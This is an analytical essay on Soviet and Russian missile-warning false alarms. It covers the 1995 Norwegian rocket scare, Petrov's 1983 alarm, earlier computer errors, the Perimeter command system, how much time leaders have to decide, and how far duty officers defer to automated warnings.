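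The rocket flew into view of the warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the officers there detected what looked like a four-stage missile with an altitude and distance similar to those of the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Podvig writes that, by all indications, the warning system generated an alarm.

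Norway had announced the launches and the areas where ships should watch for falling debris. Podvig thinks the announcement most likely never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not the warning command centre either. The rocket was also much bigger than anything launched from Andøya before, so someone who had seen the notice might still have failed to connect it with what was on the screen. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

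FAS gives the most detailed account of what followed in Moscow. A general on duty received the radar operator's information on his Krokus terminal and decided to send the alert to the highest levels. Kazbek came into operation, and alerts went off on the Chegets of Yeltsin, defence minister Pavel Grachev and chief of the General Staff Mikhail Kolesnikov.

A rocket heading for the pole should have looked less and less threatening as the radar followed it, because once the last engine stopped, the predicted impact point would have been in the Arctic. FAS suggests that the general may still have feared that the electromagnetic pulse from a single warhead exploding high above the ground would disrupt Russia's command system before a larger attack. Such a warhead would not need to be on course for a target on the ground.

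If FAS is right, this alarm went up the chain differently from the 1983 alarm. It concerned one rocket and probably rested on radar alone, since the Oko satellites watched the American missile fields. Under the rule suggested in the 2001 chapter, an alarm about one target should not have gone to the top automatically, and in this account an officer chose to send it.

It is less certain that the alert reached the president. The main source for this is Yeltsin himself, who told the press the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time and had immediately contacted the defence ministry and the military commanders. A former Russian diplomat also holds that the alert went "up to the top", including the briefcase, according to Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020).

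Podvig thinks the circumstances strongly suggest that the Cheget was not used on the 25th, the day of the launch. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were activated that day, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin on the 26th. Yeltsin could have later described that demonstration as a real use on the 25th. The evidence for the demonstration is also thin, since it comes from a message that Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, sent to Podvig in 2014.

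The first news report does not settle the matter either. On the day of the launch, Interfax, citing a defence ministry source, reported that radars had detected a missile and that Russia's missile defence had intercepted it. Russia had no missile defence in that region, and Interfax withdrew the story after about an hour. The report supports only the limited conclusion, which Podvig accepts, that news of the launch had reached some command centre in Moscow.

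Podvig's doubts are persuasive but not decisive. Yeltsin had something to gain from appearing in command, and the detailed FAS account would be easier to trust if the witnesses who saw the terminals light up were named. But any officers who knew that the Chegets had been activated had good reasons to say nothing. It is reasonable to conclude that an alarm certainly occurred and very probably reached Moscow, but that the conference of leaders is unproven.

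Russia Matters quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but then questions that description. Its sources, including the diplomat who believes that the briefcase was activated, agree that officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake and stood down. The Nuclear Museum makes a stronger claim than most accounts, that Russia's nuclear forces went on high alert. Podvig points out that even if the leaders did confer over Kavkaz that morning, the standard procedure would have allowed them to issue at most the preliminary command, and no account of the incident suggests that they issued it.

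## What leaders can order on a warning, and how long they have

The leaders who confer over Kavkaz must issue the preliminary command before they can launch a missile. The decision to launch is separate, and Soviet planners expected it to come after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

### From the conference to a launch order

According to Podvig, the General Staff can probably raise the readiness of the forces and command centres by itself in a crisis, but only the national leadership can authorize the preliminary command, which opens several communication channels for a launch order. Yarynich divides this step into a permission and a direct command. The General Staff's command centre then waits for positive confirmation of the attack, after which the leaders can issue the launch order or decide against it. Khromov told Podvig in 2002 that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against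 a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident.

An automatic alarm could therefore reach the General Staff, as one probably did in September 1983, but it could not launch missiles by itself. The leaders would have to believe the alarm, open the channels to the missiles, and then order the launch. Under the Soviet procedure, they would give that order only after explosions, which a faulty sensor cannot produce.

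A false alarm could still do some damage. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing a preliminary command is not prohibitively high because it is not a launch order, so leaders with a few minutes to think might well send one as a precaution. But the same command authorizes at least one reserve command post to order a launch on its own under certain conditions. A mistaken preliminary command would remove one of the safeguards on the missiles, though it would leave them in their silos. It is unclear how the leaders would withdraw the command once they recognized the error.

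According to Khromov, Soviet designers were supposed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. For an asteroid a kilometre across, that means roughly once in 500,000 years. This was a design target that nobody could have tested, and it did not cover a launch that leaders order because they believe a false warning. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argues that this case is the hardest to guard against. Designers can anticipate a malfunction or a break-in because the events would look different from those of a real attack, but after a convincing false warning, everyone would follow the same procedure as in a real attack.

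### How many minutes they have

According to the same article, an American missile launched at Moscow from a submarine close to Russia takes about 15 minutes or less to arrive. Satellites and radars together may not confirm an attack until 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. The 10-minute figure presumably applies to the nearby submarine, since its missile is only just leaving the water 15 minutes before impact. For a land-based missile, Podvig's 1994 article gives about 30 minutes of warning from satellites, nearly the whole flight.

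How long the people in the chain need is much less well documented, so the table below uses assumptions for their steps. The time that the leaders have for deciding is

D = t − a − c − s

Here t is the time between confirmation of the warning and impact, a is the time to assess the warning, c is the time to connect the leaders, and s is the time to send a launch order and launch the missiles.

| Event | Land-based missile (minutes before impact) | Submarine missile from nearby (minutes before impact) | Basis |
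|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 15 | Podvig (1994) for land, Podvig (2006) for submarine |
| Satellite detects it | 29 | 14 | Assumption: one minute after launch |
| Radar confirms it | 16 | 10 | Podvig (2006), using the middle of 15–17 for land |
| General Staff validates the warning | 13 | 7 | Assumption: a = 3 |
| Leaders are connected | 11 | 5 | Assumption: c = 2 |
| Last chance to order a launch before impact | 4 | 4 | Assumption: s = 4 |
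| **Time left for the leaders to decide** | **7 minutes** | **1 minute** | Arithmetic |

If the leaders acted on satellite data alone, they would have 20 minutes against a land-based missile and 5 against a submarine-launched one. Waiting for radar data would shorten that by 13 minutes for a land-based missile and 4 for a submarine-launched one.

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the assessment took two minutes longer, the leaders would have no time to discuss the submarine missile. In his 1994 article, Podvig estimated that radars would give only about 10 minutes of warning of a land-based missile, which would cut the 7 minutes to 1. His later figure is more plausible for an attack on Moscow, because a missile from Wyoming comes into radar view with about 18 minutes of its 30-minute flight left.

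The table also assumes that a satellite is working and in the right place. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Russia's satellites could not detect launches from the Pacific, and that in some attacks Russia might have no detection from any source until about 20 minutes before impact. Coverage of the Pacific is still doubtful. The United States is better placed because Russian submarines do not patrol close to its coast and its radars are far forward. In most scenarios it would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact.

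The deadline in the table is the moment a warhead hits Moscow. That would probably kill the leaders and destroy the central command posts, but most of the missile silos are hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The leaders' most urgent task is to send the preliminary command, which does not require them to decide whether to launch. If sending it takes one minute, they have 10 minutes to agree on it in the land-based case and 4 in the submarine case. This is tight, but more realistic than deciding on nuclear war in one minute.

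### Did Moscow plan to launch on warning?

In 1994 Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union acquired the capability to launch on warning only in 1982, when it integrated its warning satellites into the command system of the nuclear forces. He called launch on warning a long-standing and significant part of both superpowers' strategies. His evidence concerned the equipment's capabilities (launch dates, orbits and flight times) and included little about what the leaders intended to do with a warning.

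By 2006 he distinguished between peacetime and crisis. The Soviet Union, he wrote, was believed to have assumed that an attack would come only in a crisis, when it would have time to disperse its mobile missiles and submarines and move its leaders to protected command centres. Its forces therefore could not and did not rely on the warning system to launch before impact in peacetime. In a crisis Russia did seem to have the option to launch before impact, and he called this "most certainly the primary mission" of the warning system.

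His 2025 paper puts much more weight on retaliation. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile design bureaus argued over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A high-level government commission recommended deep second strike, with missiles in hardened silos. According to Podvig, planners also considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars could not detect an attack early enough.

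The planners could also accept heavy losses, because they wanted guaranteed retaliation against relatively few targets. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers to survive, and thought the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to move towards launch under attack. It hardened its forces so that a missile could still launch after warheads had hit neighbouring silos, but it still expected explosions to trigger a launch.

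The 1982 date and the later account are compatible, because a country can have a capability without planning to rely on it. Podvig still writes that the Soviet system technically allowed the leaders to launch on warning data alone. In his 2002 history, he writes that the integrated warning system planned in about 1972 would make launch on warning possible. So some designers wanted the option even after the commission had recommended a different strategy.

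Many Western writers treat launch on warning as Russia's actual policy. One example is an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2015) about a joint appeal by American and Russian generals for both countries to renounce it. The generals argued that this would not weaken deterrence, because both countries had forces able to survive a first strike. The Russian signatories presumably knew something about Russia's plans, which makes the appeal better evidence of its policy than most commentary. But many translators use "launch on warning" for *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, so the Russians may have meant launch under attack.

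Researchers who estimate the risk of accidental war also have to make assumptions about Russian procedures. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled wars that begin when American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for a real attack. They used fault trees, which break an accident down into the events that have to coincide, and Poisson processes, which treat alarms as random events with a given average rate. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), they assume that the procedures have been in place since about 1975, and acknowledge that there is little public data on how often Soviet and Russian officers held the equivalent of American threat conferences. That date is probably too early for the Soviet Union, since Podvig dates both the integration of the satellites and the move to launch under attack to the early 1980s.

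A much simpler formula than theirs shows how much the choice of procedure matters:

r = f × v × w

Here r is the expected number of mistaken launches a year, f the number of serious false alarms a year, v the chance that the leaders believe one, and w the chance that they then launch before any explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years and the leaders believe one in a hundred. If they launch before any explosion in half of those cases, a mistaken launch happens about once in 2,000 years. If they do so in only 1 in 100, it happens about once in 100,000 years. Assuming the wrong launch posture could therefore make an estimate of the risk wrong by a factor of 50.

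The Soviet Union did little to correct the assumption that its procedure was like the American one. Podvig writes that it never tried to explain to the United States its emphasis on retaliation, and that its 1982 declaration of no first use met with considerable skepticism.

Podvig's later reading is better supported for the Soviet period. Khromov and Yarynich both knew the system from the inside, and the times in the table make launch on warning almost useless against a submarine close to the coast. Launch on warning would be more feasible against land-based missiles alone, but an attacker that also had submarines would have little reason not to use them. The support for Podvig's reading is weaker for today's Russia, because Khromov's and Yarynich's accounts predate the new sensors.

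Podvig's view that Russia had a strong peacetime bias against trusting its warnings also depended on the system's poor condition in 2006. He warned that an upgrade would raise operators' confidence, perhaps more than the system's performance justified, and that a sudden repair would be especially dangerous because operators would have no time to learn the new equipment's faults. Russia has since made a large upgrade, though over many years, which has given its officers some chance to adjust.

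### What "reliable data" means in the nuclear doctrine

Since June 2020 Russia has publicly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles attacking" its own territory or that of its allies. The doctrine of November 2024 extended this to "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means". Podvig, who quotes both versions, considers them a clear sign that Russia might launch solely on data from its warning system. But he thinks the government may have chosen the wording to make an attacker less certain of the outcome, and that the wording does not make launch on warning the preferred option.

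There is a good argument that the wording is more than signalling. The 2020 doctrine lists an enemy's use of nuclear weapons as a separate condition, so the clause about launch data would have been unnecessary if Russia always intended to wait for nuclear explosions. The officials who drafted the doctrine evidently wanted at least the right to act sooner.

Neither version explains who decides that data is reliable, or whether a satellite report without radar confirmation could qualify. The 2020 clause sets no minimum number of missiles, so under its wording a single missile would be enough. The 2024 clause requires a "massive" launch, but it also covers aircraft. The Voronezh radars cannot detect low-flying cruise missiles at long range, so at least some of the data would have to come from air-defence sensors, which have their own operators and errors.

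The doctrine does not mention the preliminary command or the wait for explosions either. For the leaders, that wait seems to have been a rule, not a physical lock. A Russian president could therefore change the rule without changing any equipment, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Podvig reasonably infers that the basic procedure has stayed the same, but the published doctrine does not confirm it.

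### Perimeter and the reserve command posts

The leaders might send the preliminary command and then die before they could order a launch. The Soviet solution is usually called the Dead Hand, or Perimeter, though strictly Perimeter is only one part of it. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) describes Perimeter as one of many communication systems that can deliver a launch order. Perimeter's missiles fly over the country and transmit the order directly to the silos, and in later versions also to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Silo-based missiles that had survived the attack would then launch without any action by their crews. The modern equivalents of Perimeter's missiles are probably the three Sirena-M missiles that *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists as deployed in 2022, which carry a command and control module instead of warheads.

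Somebody still has to give the order that these missiles transmit. If the leaders cannot, the task falls to a reserve command post, and Podvig gives three conditions for it to act:

- The leaders have already issued the preliminary command.
- The post has lost contact with the leaders and with the General Staff's central command post.
- It has confirmation of nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

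A false alarm could lead to the first of these conditions but cannot cause the explosions. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, a post that has confirmed all three conditions could use its own authorization codes.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* gives an older popular account that differs slightly from Podvig's. Once somebody has turned the system on, it searches for signs of nuclear explosions with seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If it finds them, it checks its links to the General Staff. If a link works and no further signs of attack appear for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to the people in a bunker, whereas in Podvig's account the leaders grant that authority in advance.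 In both accounts, a person can still make the last decision on whether to launch.

Soviet officials considered removing that person. A 1985 Central Committee document, which Podvig analysed in 2006, discusses a fully automatic response that senior officials could switch on during a "threatening period" while informing the adversary. The document also contains a complaint that the idea was getting too little attention, from which Podvig concludes that the system did not work this way at the time. According to The Insider, Perimeter's designers also considered a version in which the command missiles would launch unless a stop order arrived within a set time, but abandoned it because they might not have been able to stop the process.

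The question came up again in September 2026, when The Sunday Times, the Danish organization Danwatch and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian group, published a joint investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. The reporters used procurement records and satellite images to document very large building works since 2018, and concluded that Russia had revived the Dead Hand. They also cited Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade. He wrote that the system can now work in both "automated" mode, which in Russian military usage means that it helps people to act, and "automatic" mode, in which it acts without them. In 2026 he wrote that the site had the technical capability for an automatic retaliatory strike.

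Podvig rejects the word "revived". A poster that the Dossier Center found shows that construction of the site began in 1982, and he argues that the site has operated for a long time and that Russia never deactivated it. Khalin's account is valuable evidence of what engineers built, but a technical capability does not establish which mode the duty officers use. Procurement records cannot establish this either, because both modes require cable and concrete.

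Podvig also thinks the automatic mode is less new and less important than it sounds. He says the capability already existed in the 1980s. If the rule is to launch when certain conditions are met, he asks, does it matter whether an officer turns the key after seeing a red light or the light's signal goes directly to the launch circuit? It matters little if the officer knows only that the light is on. But an officer might try another telephone line, or doubt that one explosion and a broken cable amount to a war. A circuit would allow for such cases only if its designers had thought of them.

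Podvig is more worried about the early steps, in which the military assesses the warning data and the leaders issue the preliminary command. He writes that these steps are already automated, and that making them fully automatic would be a real problem. Leaders who approve whatever the warning system reports would add very little protection, even though the procedure formally requires their consent. The proposal of the 1980s would have reduced the warning system's role further. He presumes that the leaders would have issued the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, before any sensor had detected a missile, so that an explosion and a loss of contact would have been enough to start a launch.

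## What duty officers did when the computers were wrong

Leaders on a Kavkaz call can check almost nothing, so any reason to doubt an alarm has to come from the officers who saw it first. Soviet duty officers dealt with computer errors several times between the mid-1970s and 1983. The accounts are patchy. They give some idea of what an officer could see during an alarm, but are less clear on whether he could stop a false alarm from being sent on or could only argue against it afterward.

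### Five launches from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a klaxon sounded at Serpukhov-15, where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five in all. Computers made this first assessment because people could not have kept up. Votintsev recalls in the 2019 book compiled for his centenary that the satellites detected thousands of aircraft taking off on afterburner every day, and the software had to discard them all. The satellites' designers were particularly proud of leaving the assessment to a computer.

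The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to Podvig. The satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported to the warning army's command post that he judged the alarm false. He later gave several reasons: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, the United States would not attack with a handful of missiles, and the system was new and known to raise false alarms.

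The equipment check could not show that the alarm was false, because the fault lay in how the software interpreted an unusual scene. The lack of visual confirmation was also weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds, since the glare that may have triggered the alarm might also have hidden a real plume from the visual telescope. Yevgeny Gavrilin, who sat on the inquiry, writes in the Votintsev book that the alarm came as the satellite's field of view crossed the line between night and day, and he compares the effect to driving out of a dim tunnel into sunlight. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds acted as mirrors. They calculate that a line from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, through the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana pointed straight at the sun when the klaxon sounded. On either explanation, the alarm and the picture came from the same satellite, which had a bad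 viewing angle.

Petrov's best argument was the number of missiles. Its weight follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence in a real attack ÷ chance of it in a false alarm)

In the invented crisis used earlier to compare sensors, a single sensor's alarm had a 45 per cent chance of being real. Suppose that 1 real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that half of all false alarms would be that small. An alarm showing five missiles or fewer would then have a 1.6 per cent chance of being real. Suppose also that the visual picture would be blank in one real attack out of five and in nine false alarms out of ten. A blank picture would then lower the chance to 0.4 per cent. If glare would have blanked the picture whether or not the attack was real, the chance would stay at 1.6 per cent.

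This argument works only against a small false alarm. If the fault had produced 200 launches, the count would have been evidence of a real attack, and Petrov would have had only his distrust of a new system and his sense of the political situation to set against it. He probably had more reason for that distrust than most duty officers because, according to a TIME article reproduced on the AI Incident Database, he had helped to design and install the centre. When TIME asked him about his heroism in 2015, he said he was just doing his job.

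### Did the alarm leave the warning system?

Sources disagree seriously about how far the alarm travelled. Podvig thinks it probably reached the General Staff. The article by Forden and colleagues offers some support, because Petrov's later account suggests that General Staff officers were calling him for more information, which they could hardly have done without knowing that something had happened.

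Gavrilin remembers the event differently. He writes that the system produced false information "of the highest degree of danger", but that, thank God, it was contained inside the system and kept from the country's main command posts. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on GlobalSecurity.org, similarly treats the event as a failure of one subsystem. In this version, the satellites' data reached the warning system's command post, but no false warning went out to the posts it serves.

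Gavrilin is a strong witness because he spent three days and nights examining the failure with access to the satellite's telemetry. But he wrote long afterwards, and he had represented the defence ministry department that ordered the system, so he had some interest in its reputation. The list is much weaker evidence. It is unsigned, contains stray reference numbers copied from another text, and is so roughly translated that it places Russia's aerospace defence forces in the East Kazakhstan region, apparently because the two share a Russian abbreviation. It may depend on the same insiders as Gavrilin.

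Both versions could be partly right. The 2001 chapter on Soviet nuclear operations distinguished a satellite-only "missile attack" signal from a second signal sent after radar confirmation. The General Staff may have received the first signal, or only a telephone call, and never the second. The warning centre near Moscow would then have held back the full alert because the radars showed no matching tracks. Gavrilin does not say who or what kept the information from spreading, so it could have been a rule in the software, an officer at the warning centre, or Petrov's own report. If it was an officer, somebody in the Soviet chain had the power to withhold an alarm, at least one based on satellites alone.

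### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Popular accounts say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, or may have. *The Man Who Saved the World*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes an officer with a gut feeling who resisted both protocol and pressure to act quickly, and whose decision may have saved the world from all-out nuclear war. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, gives a similar account for the History Channel's website, though she has Petrov starting his shift on the evening of the 26th, most of a day after the alarm.

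The situation at the time gives this reading some support. A Soviet fighter had shot down a civilian airliner over the Sea of Japan three weeks earlier, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for November could be cover for an attack. They also expected to have little time to decide. Colonel General Yesin, who worked at missile forces headquarters that autumn, recalled in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that in exercises the senior leaders needed at least three or four minutes to reach a decision. Missile officers worried that the general secretary would take too long. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, the officers above him would have received the same warning from the computer and from the human expert responsible. No radar could have shown that the alarm was false for the first twelve minutes or so, and the leaders might have sent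 the preliminary command in that time.

Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The launch order was supposed to come only after explosions, and the officers at the three levels of command between Petrov and the leaders knew the system was unreliable. He finds no evidence that the higher command posts were preparing to treat the alarm as a real attack, or that the General Staff considered acting on it. He thinks they would probably have recognized it as false even without Petrov's report.

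Podvig also co-wrote the 2000 article with Forden and a third author. It calls the incident "all but disastrous" and notes that it was unclear what launch authority arrangements were in place in 1983. Much of his later account of those arrangements comes from his 2002 interview with Khromov and from Yarynich's 2003 book. He therefore seems to have changed his view because he had better information about the launch procedure, not because he learned anything new about Petrov's night.

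Podvig is probably right that Petrov did not prevent a nuclear war. To launch, the leaders would have had to abandon their rule of waiting for explosions when the radars had detected nothing. His claim that others would have caught the error anyway is less certain. The lack of evidence that senior officers believed the alarm is weak support for it, because the inquiry's papers remain closed and Petrov reported early enough that nobody had to judge the alarm without his report. Nobody knows what the senior officers would have done if he had confirmed the alarm or said nothing.

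### Whom the inquiry blamed

Whether officers are willing to say the computer is wrong depends partly on how earlier officers were treated for doing so. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because they would rather blame human error than admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service.

Gavrilin, who argued against Votintsev, writes in the Votintsev book that Votintsev and his subordinates worked hard to show that the crews were blameless and that the fault lay with the people who ordered and wrote the software. The chief designer's representative argued that the military unit had operated the system badly. Gavrilin, then a colonel, held out against Votintsev, a colonel general, by sketching his arguments on paper.

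These accounts are compatible if the pressure on Petrov came from the designers' side, but neither names the people who tried to blame him. The inquiry group finally agreed that the satellite's passage across the line between day and night had caused the alarm. Engineers would have to collect data on such crossings and adjust the programs to allow for them. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic, where it could view the American missile fields from a different angle.

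Both repairs were sensible changes to the machine. None of the accounts mentions new authority for duty officers or a new rule about what they should do when they disagree with the computer.

### When test data looked like an attack

A unit commander's unannounced training run caused the false alarm of 13 January 1978. People fed false data into the computer at a Siberian radar site, and it processed the data as designed. The alert reached the General Staff before the army command post called it off. Podvig, who relies on a 2003 history by Mikhail Pervov, adds that the commander was showing the system to a visiting senior party official and that the simulated attack came from China.

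*Soviet / Russian False Alarms* adds that the site was the Irkutsk radar and that the alarm came at 9:08 in the morning, but it places the error during preparations for the visit. It also describes a single Chinese missile, while Podvig writes of a missile attack. Both accounts agree that a simulator produced the data and that the false warning went beyond the radar site.

The officers at higher posts could not have recognized the error from the data, because a good simulator produces tracks that look real. The unit's commander knew the fact they were missing, and they could have learned it by telephoning Irkutsk. Podvig does not explain how the army command post found out, but a person at a middle level of the chain could cancel an alarm that the General Staff had already received.

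The same list records a stranger event on 30 July 1978. The Irkutsk radar correctly detected a planned Chinese test missile heading for China's Taklamakan Desert. The program nonetheless sent out the missile attack signal, then corrected itself 25 seconds later and showed the impact point on Chinese territory. To save computer memory, programmers had given the protected area a simplified outline that did not follow the real border. Nobody could have read the warning, checked it against a map and approved it within half a minute. If the entry is accurate, it is the clearest sign that a warning could leave the system without anyone's consent. The source is anonymous, though an insider would remember the detail about computer memory and an inventor would be unlikely to think of it.

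In March 1979 the reserve computer also raised a false alarm. Podvig, again citing Pervov, writes that the system treated an American missile trajectory that engineers used for calibration as real. According to the list, the crew of the warning command post was testing the combat program on the reserve computer with a reference trajectory, the path of a missile from an American base to a Soviet city. A report about disconnecting this trajectory went unheard, and the crew switched the computer to combat mode while the reference missile was still in it.

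The officers' only real decision in this incident was to change modes before the alarm. After the switch, the computer could not distinguish a calibration missile from an enemy one. Neither source records how far the alarm went, how long it lasted or who cancelled it, so the incident is more useful as evidence of how a crew can cause a false alarm than of how a crew responds to one. Podvig notes that nobody activated the launch procedure in response to this incident or the one in January 1978.

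### The order that one command centre obeyed

In the mid-1970s, a technical malfunction automatically generated a false order for the Strategic Rocket Forces to go on combat alert. The order apparently went to the force's central command post and to those of its missile armies and divisions, about thirty in all. Officers at one division's command post obeyed and put their unit on alert. Those at the other posts recognized the order as an error and did not follow it.

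Podvig takes the story from Yarynich's 2003 book, which seems to be the only source. Yarynich was well placed to know about it, although nobody has published the order or the names of the officers. The order, which Yarynich calls a "preliminary command", was the kind used to raise the readiness of the forces in a crisis. It would not have made a launch order possible, so his term makes the incident sound worse than it was. Podvig does not record what the officers saw on their equipment, how they recognized the mistake, or who stood the one division down.

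About 29 commands in 30 got it right, which is reassuring, but the result also shows the limits of relying on many separate judgments. If each officer independently had a 29 in 30 chance of refusing a false order, the chance that all thirty would refuse would be only 36 per cent, and one officer who believes the order is enough to cause trouble. When a false warning passes up a single chain, one sceptical officer can raise the doubt, provided that the people above him listen. The thirty centres may not have been independent, because a puzzled duty officer could have called his superiors or a neighbouring division before doing anything.

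### Objecting to an alarm and holding it back

Most of the evidence suggests that an officer could add his judgment to an alarm but could not stop the alarm from going up the chain of command. In January 1978 the General Staff received the alarm first and the cancellation later. In July 1978 the program sent out its mistake and then its own correction. By Podvig's account, Petrov's opinion in 1983 followed the computer's alarm up the same chain. Votintsev's description of the equipment also supports this. He writes in the Votintsev book that the system's command posts automatically issued warnings to the command posts of the supreme command and the armed services, where Krokus panels displayed them.

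Gavrilin's version of 1983 is the main evidence to the contrary. The rule may have differed by source, so that the warning centre's combined assessment went straight to the Krokus panels while an alarm from the satellites alone had to wait at the centre. That would be consistent with both Gavrilin's version and the two incidents of 1978, which began at a radar. It would also mean that officers trusted the automatic part of the system most.

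Whether an objection works as a veto depends on timing. Suppose that the General Staff receives a false alarm at once and the objection five minutes later. If its procedure takes ten minutes, the objection is as good as a veto. If its duty officer calls the leaders after three, they have only the computer's information for two minutes. The alarm of January 1978 lasted until seven minutes before the projected impact, when the leaders would have had almost no time to act on a real attack. A late cancellation is still useful if a country waits for explosions before retaliating, but it could be too late if the country launches on warning.

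### Whether today's crews have the same room

False alarms continued after the Soviet Union ended, according to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*. In 2012 the warning system falsely signaled that its second echelon, the radars, had detected a launch. The combat programs were not working together consistently when they processed data from the radars at Balkhash, in Kazakhstan, and Sofrino, near Moscow. The list cites General S. A. Lobov, then a deputy commander, who blamed the wider problem on a reorganization that had abolished the warning army's command and split up systems that had to interact. The General Staff's central command post was involved, but the garbled translation leaves unclear whether it sent or received the signal.

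Something similar happened in August 2015, when the Dunay-3U radar, part of the space surveillance network, passed false information to the warning command post. The crews at the radar and the command post were not ready to deal with each other, and they had no satellite data to check the radar against because Russia had no working warning satellites that month. These two entries need confirmation from a better source, but they are the most recent evidence about false alarms that bears on the present system. Both describe faults in the connections between systems.

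Today's crews have a modest role, according to official descriptions. The defence ministry, quoted by The War Zone, calls the warning system one of the first to detect possible missile attacks "in a fully automatic mode". The same article describes a ground centre that assesses the reliability of a satellite detection before an automated warning is issued. An officer could veto the warning at that stage only if an officer, rather than software, makes the assessment.

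Zverev said in www1.ru that a missile defence crew mainly keeps the algorithm working. Any crew that supervises a computer this way may not notice when a system that seems to be working is wrong. In September 1983 the crew checked that the system was functioning, and as far as they could tell it was. An officer whose job ended there would have had to report that the equipment was in order, and his superiors could easily have taken that as confirmation of the warning. Petrov was useful because he also asked whether the computer's conclusion made sense. That takes some knowledge of how an attack would look, and preferably a picture or another sensor to compare the conclusion with. It is unknown whether the officers who watch the Tundra satellites still have such a picture.

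Some of Petrov's reasons for doubt hold up better today than others. His argument about numbers still holds for a handful of missiles. His argument from politics is weaker, because Podvig thinks hostility between Russia and the United States is now more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis, though he allows that the danger may also have made everyone more careful. Modernization was most likely to remove Petrov's third reason, his distrust of a new and erratic system. Even the Soviet satellites' reputation improved quickly, and by the mid-1980s Votintsev regarded them as the most reliable part of the system.

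Today's officers may not have less time than those in 1983. A missile from the United States still takes about half an hour, as Yesin points out. The weapon he feared most in 1983 was the Pershing II, which he expected to reach Moscow from Western Europe in six to eight minutes, leaving the general secretary about two minutes to decide. A 1987 treaty eliminated the Pershing II. The crew may also have gained a minute or so, since a satellite that looks straight down can detect a missile before it climbs into view against dark space. The time between detection and a finished assessment has probably shrunk, and the system's designer now puts it at seconds. If the warning goes out that fast, the officers further up have it before the crew has started its checks.

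### How far people defer to a machine

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of accepting a computer's output despite evidence that should raise doubts. In the usual experiment, volunteers do a monitoring or diagnostic task with a computer aid that is right on most trials but set to be wrong on a few. A second group does the task without the aid. Experimenters can attribute mistakes to the aid if only the first group makes them.

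Experiments that give volunteers faulty automated advice are relevant, but their results do not transfer easily to a warning centre. The volunteers usually work alone, risk nothing by being wrong, and meet the faulty advice within an hour or two. A duty officer may wait years for a false alarm of the most serious kind. He works with a crew, can telephone other posts, and knows that confirming a false alarm or dismissing a real attack could be terrible. An officer who has studied old false alarms may be harder to fool, while one who has spent hundreds of drills confirming simulated attacks may confirm a false one out of habit. There is no public experiment on Russian warning crews. The closest substitute is the false order of the 1970s, which tested real officers without their knowledge, but it tested their response to an order from above and gives only one result.

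A calculation shows what is at stake, using invented numbers again. Take the crisis from the comparison of sensors, with the same chance of detection, and suppose that the duty officer recognizes 80 per cent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of real ones. If he calls the alarm false, the chance that it is real is

P = pdm / (pdm + fh)

where p, d and f have the same meanings as in the sensor example, h is the officer's 80 per cent and m his 10 per cent. If he confirms the alarm, (1 − m) replaces m and (1 − h) replaces h.

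| The system's false alarms | Chance the alarm is real, before he speaks | If he calls it false | If he confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 8% | 1% | 27% |
| One in 10 years | 45% | 9% | 79% |
| One in 100 years | 89% | 51% | 97% |

The officer's judgment is equally good in every row, but his objection carries less weight as the system becomes more reliable. With the most reliable system, leaders who hear that he thinks the alarm is false should still consider it slightly more likely than not to be real. That would be correct if the system were as reliable as they believed. But if it raised a false alarm every year and they believed it raised one in a hundred years, they would hear his objection and still see an even chance of attack, when the real chance was 1 per cent.

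The figures in the last column apply only if the officer judges each alarm for himself. If he confirms every alarm, his confirmation doesn't change the chance that an alarm is real. With one false alarm in ten years, that chance is 45 per cent, but leaders who believe he checked the alarm independently would put it at 79 per cent.

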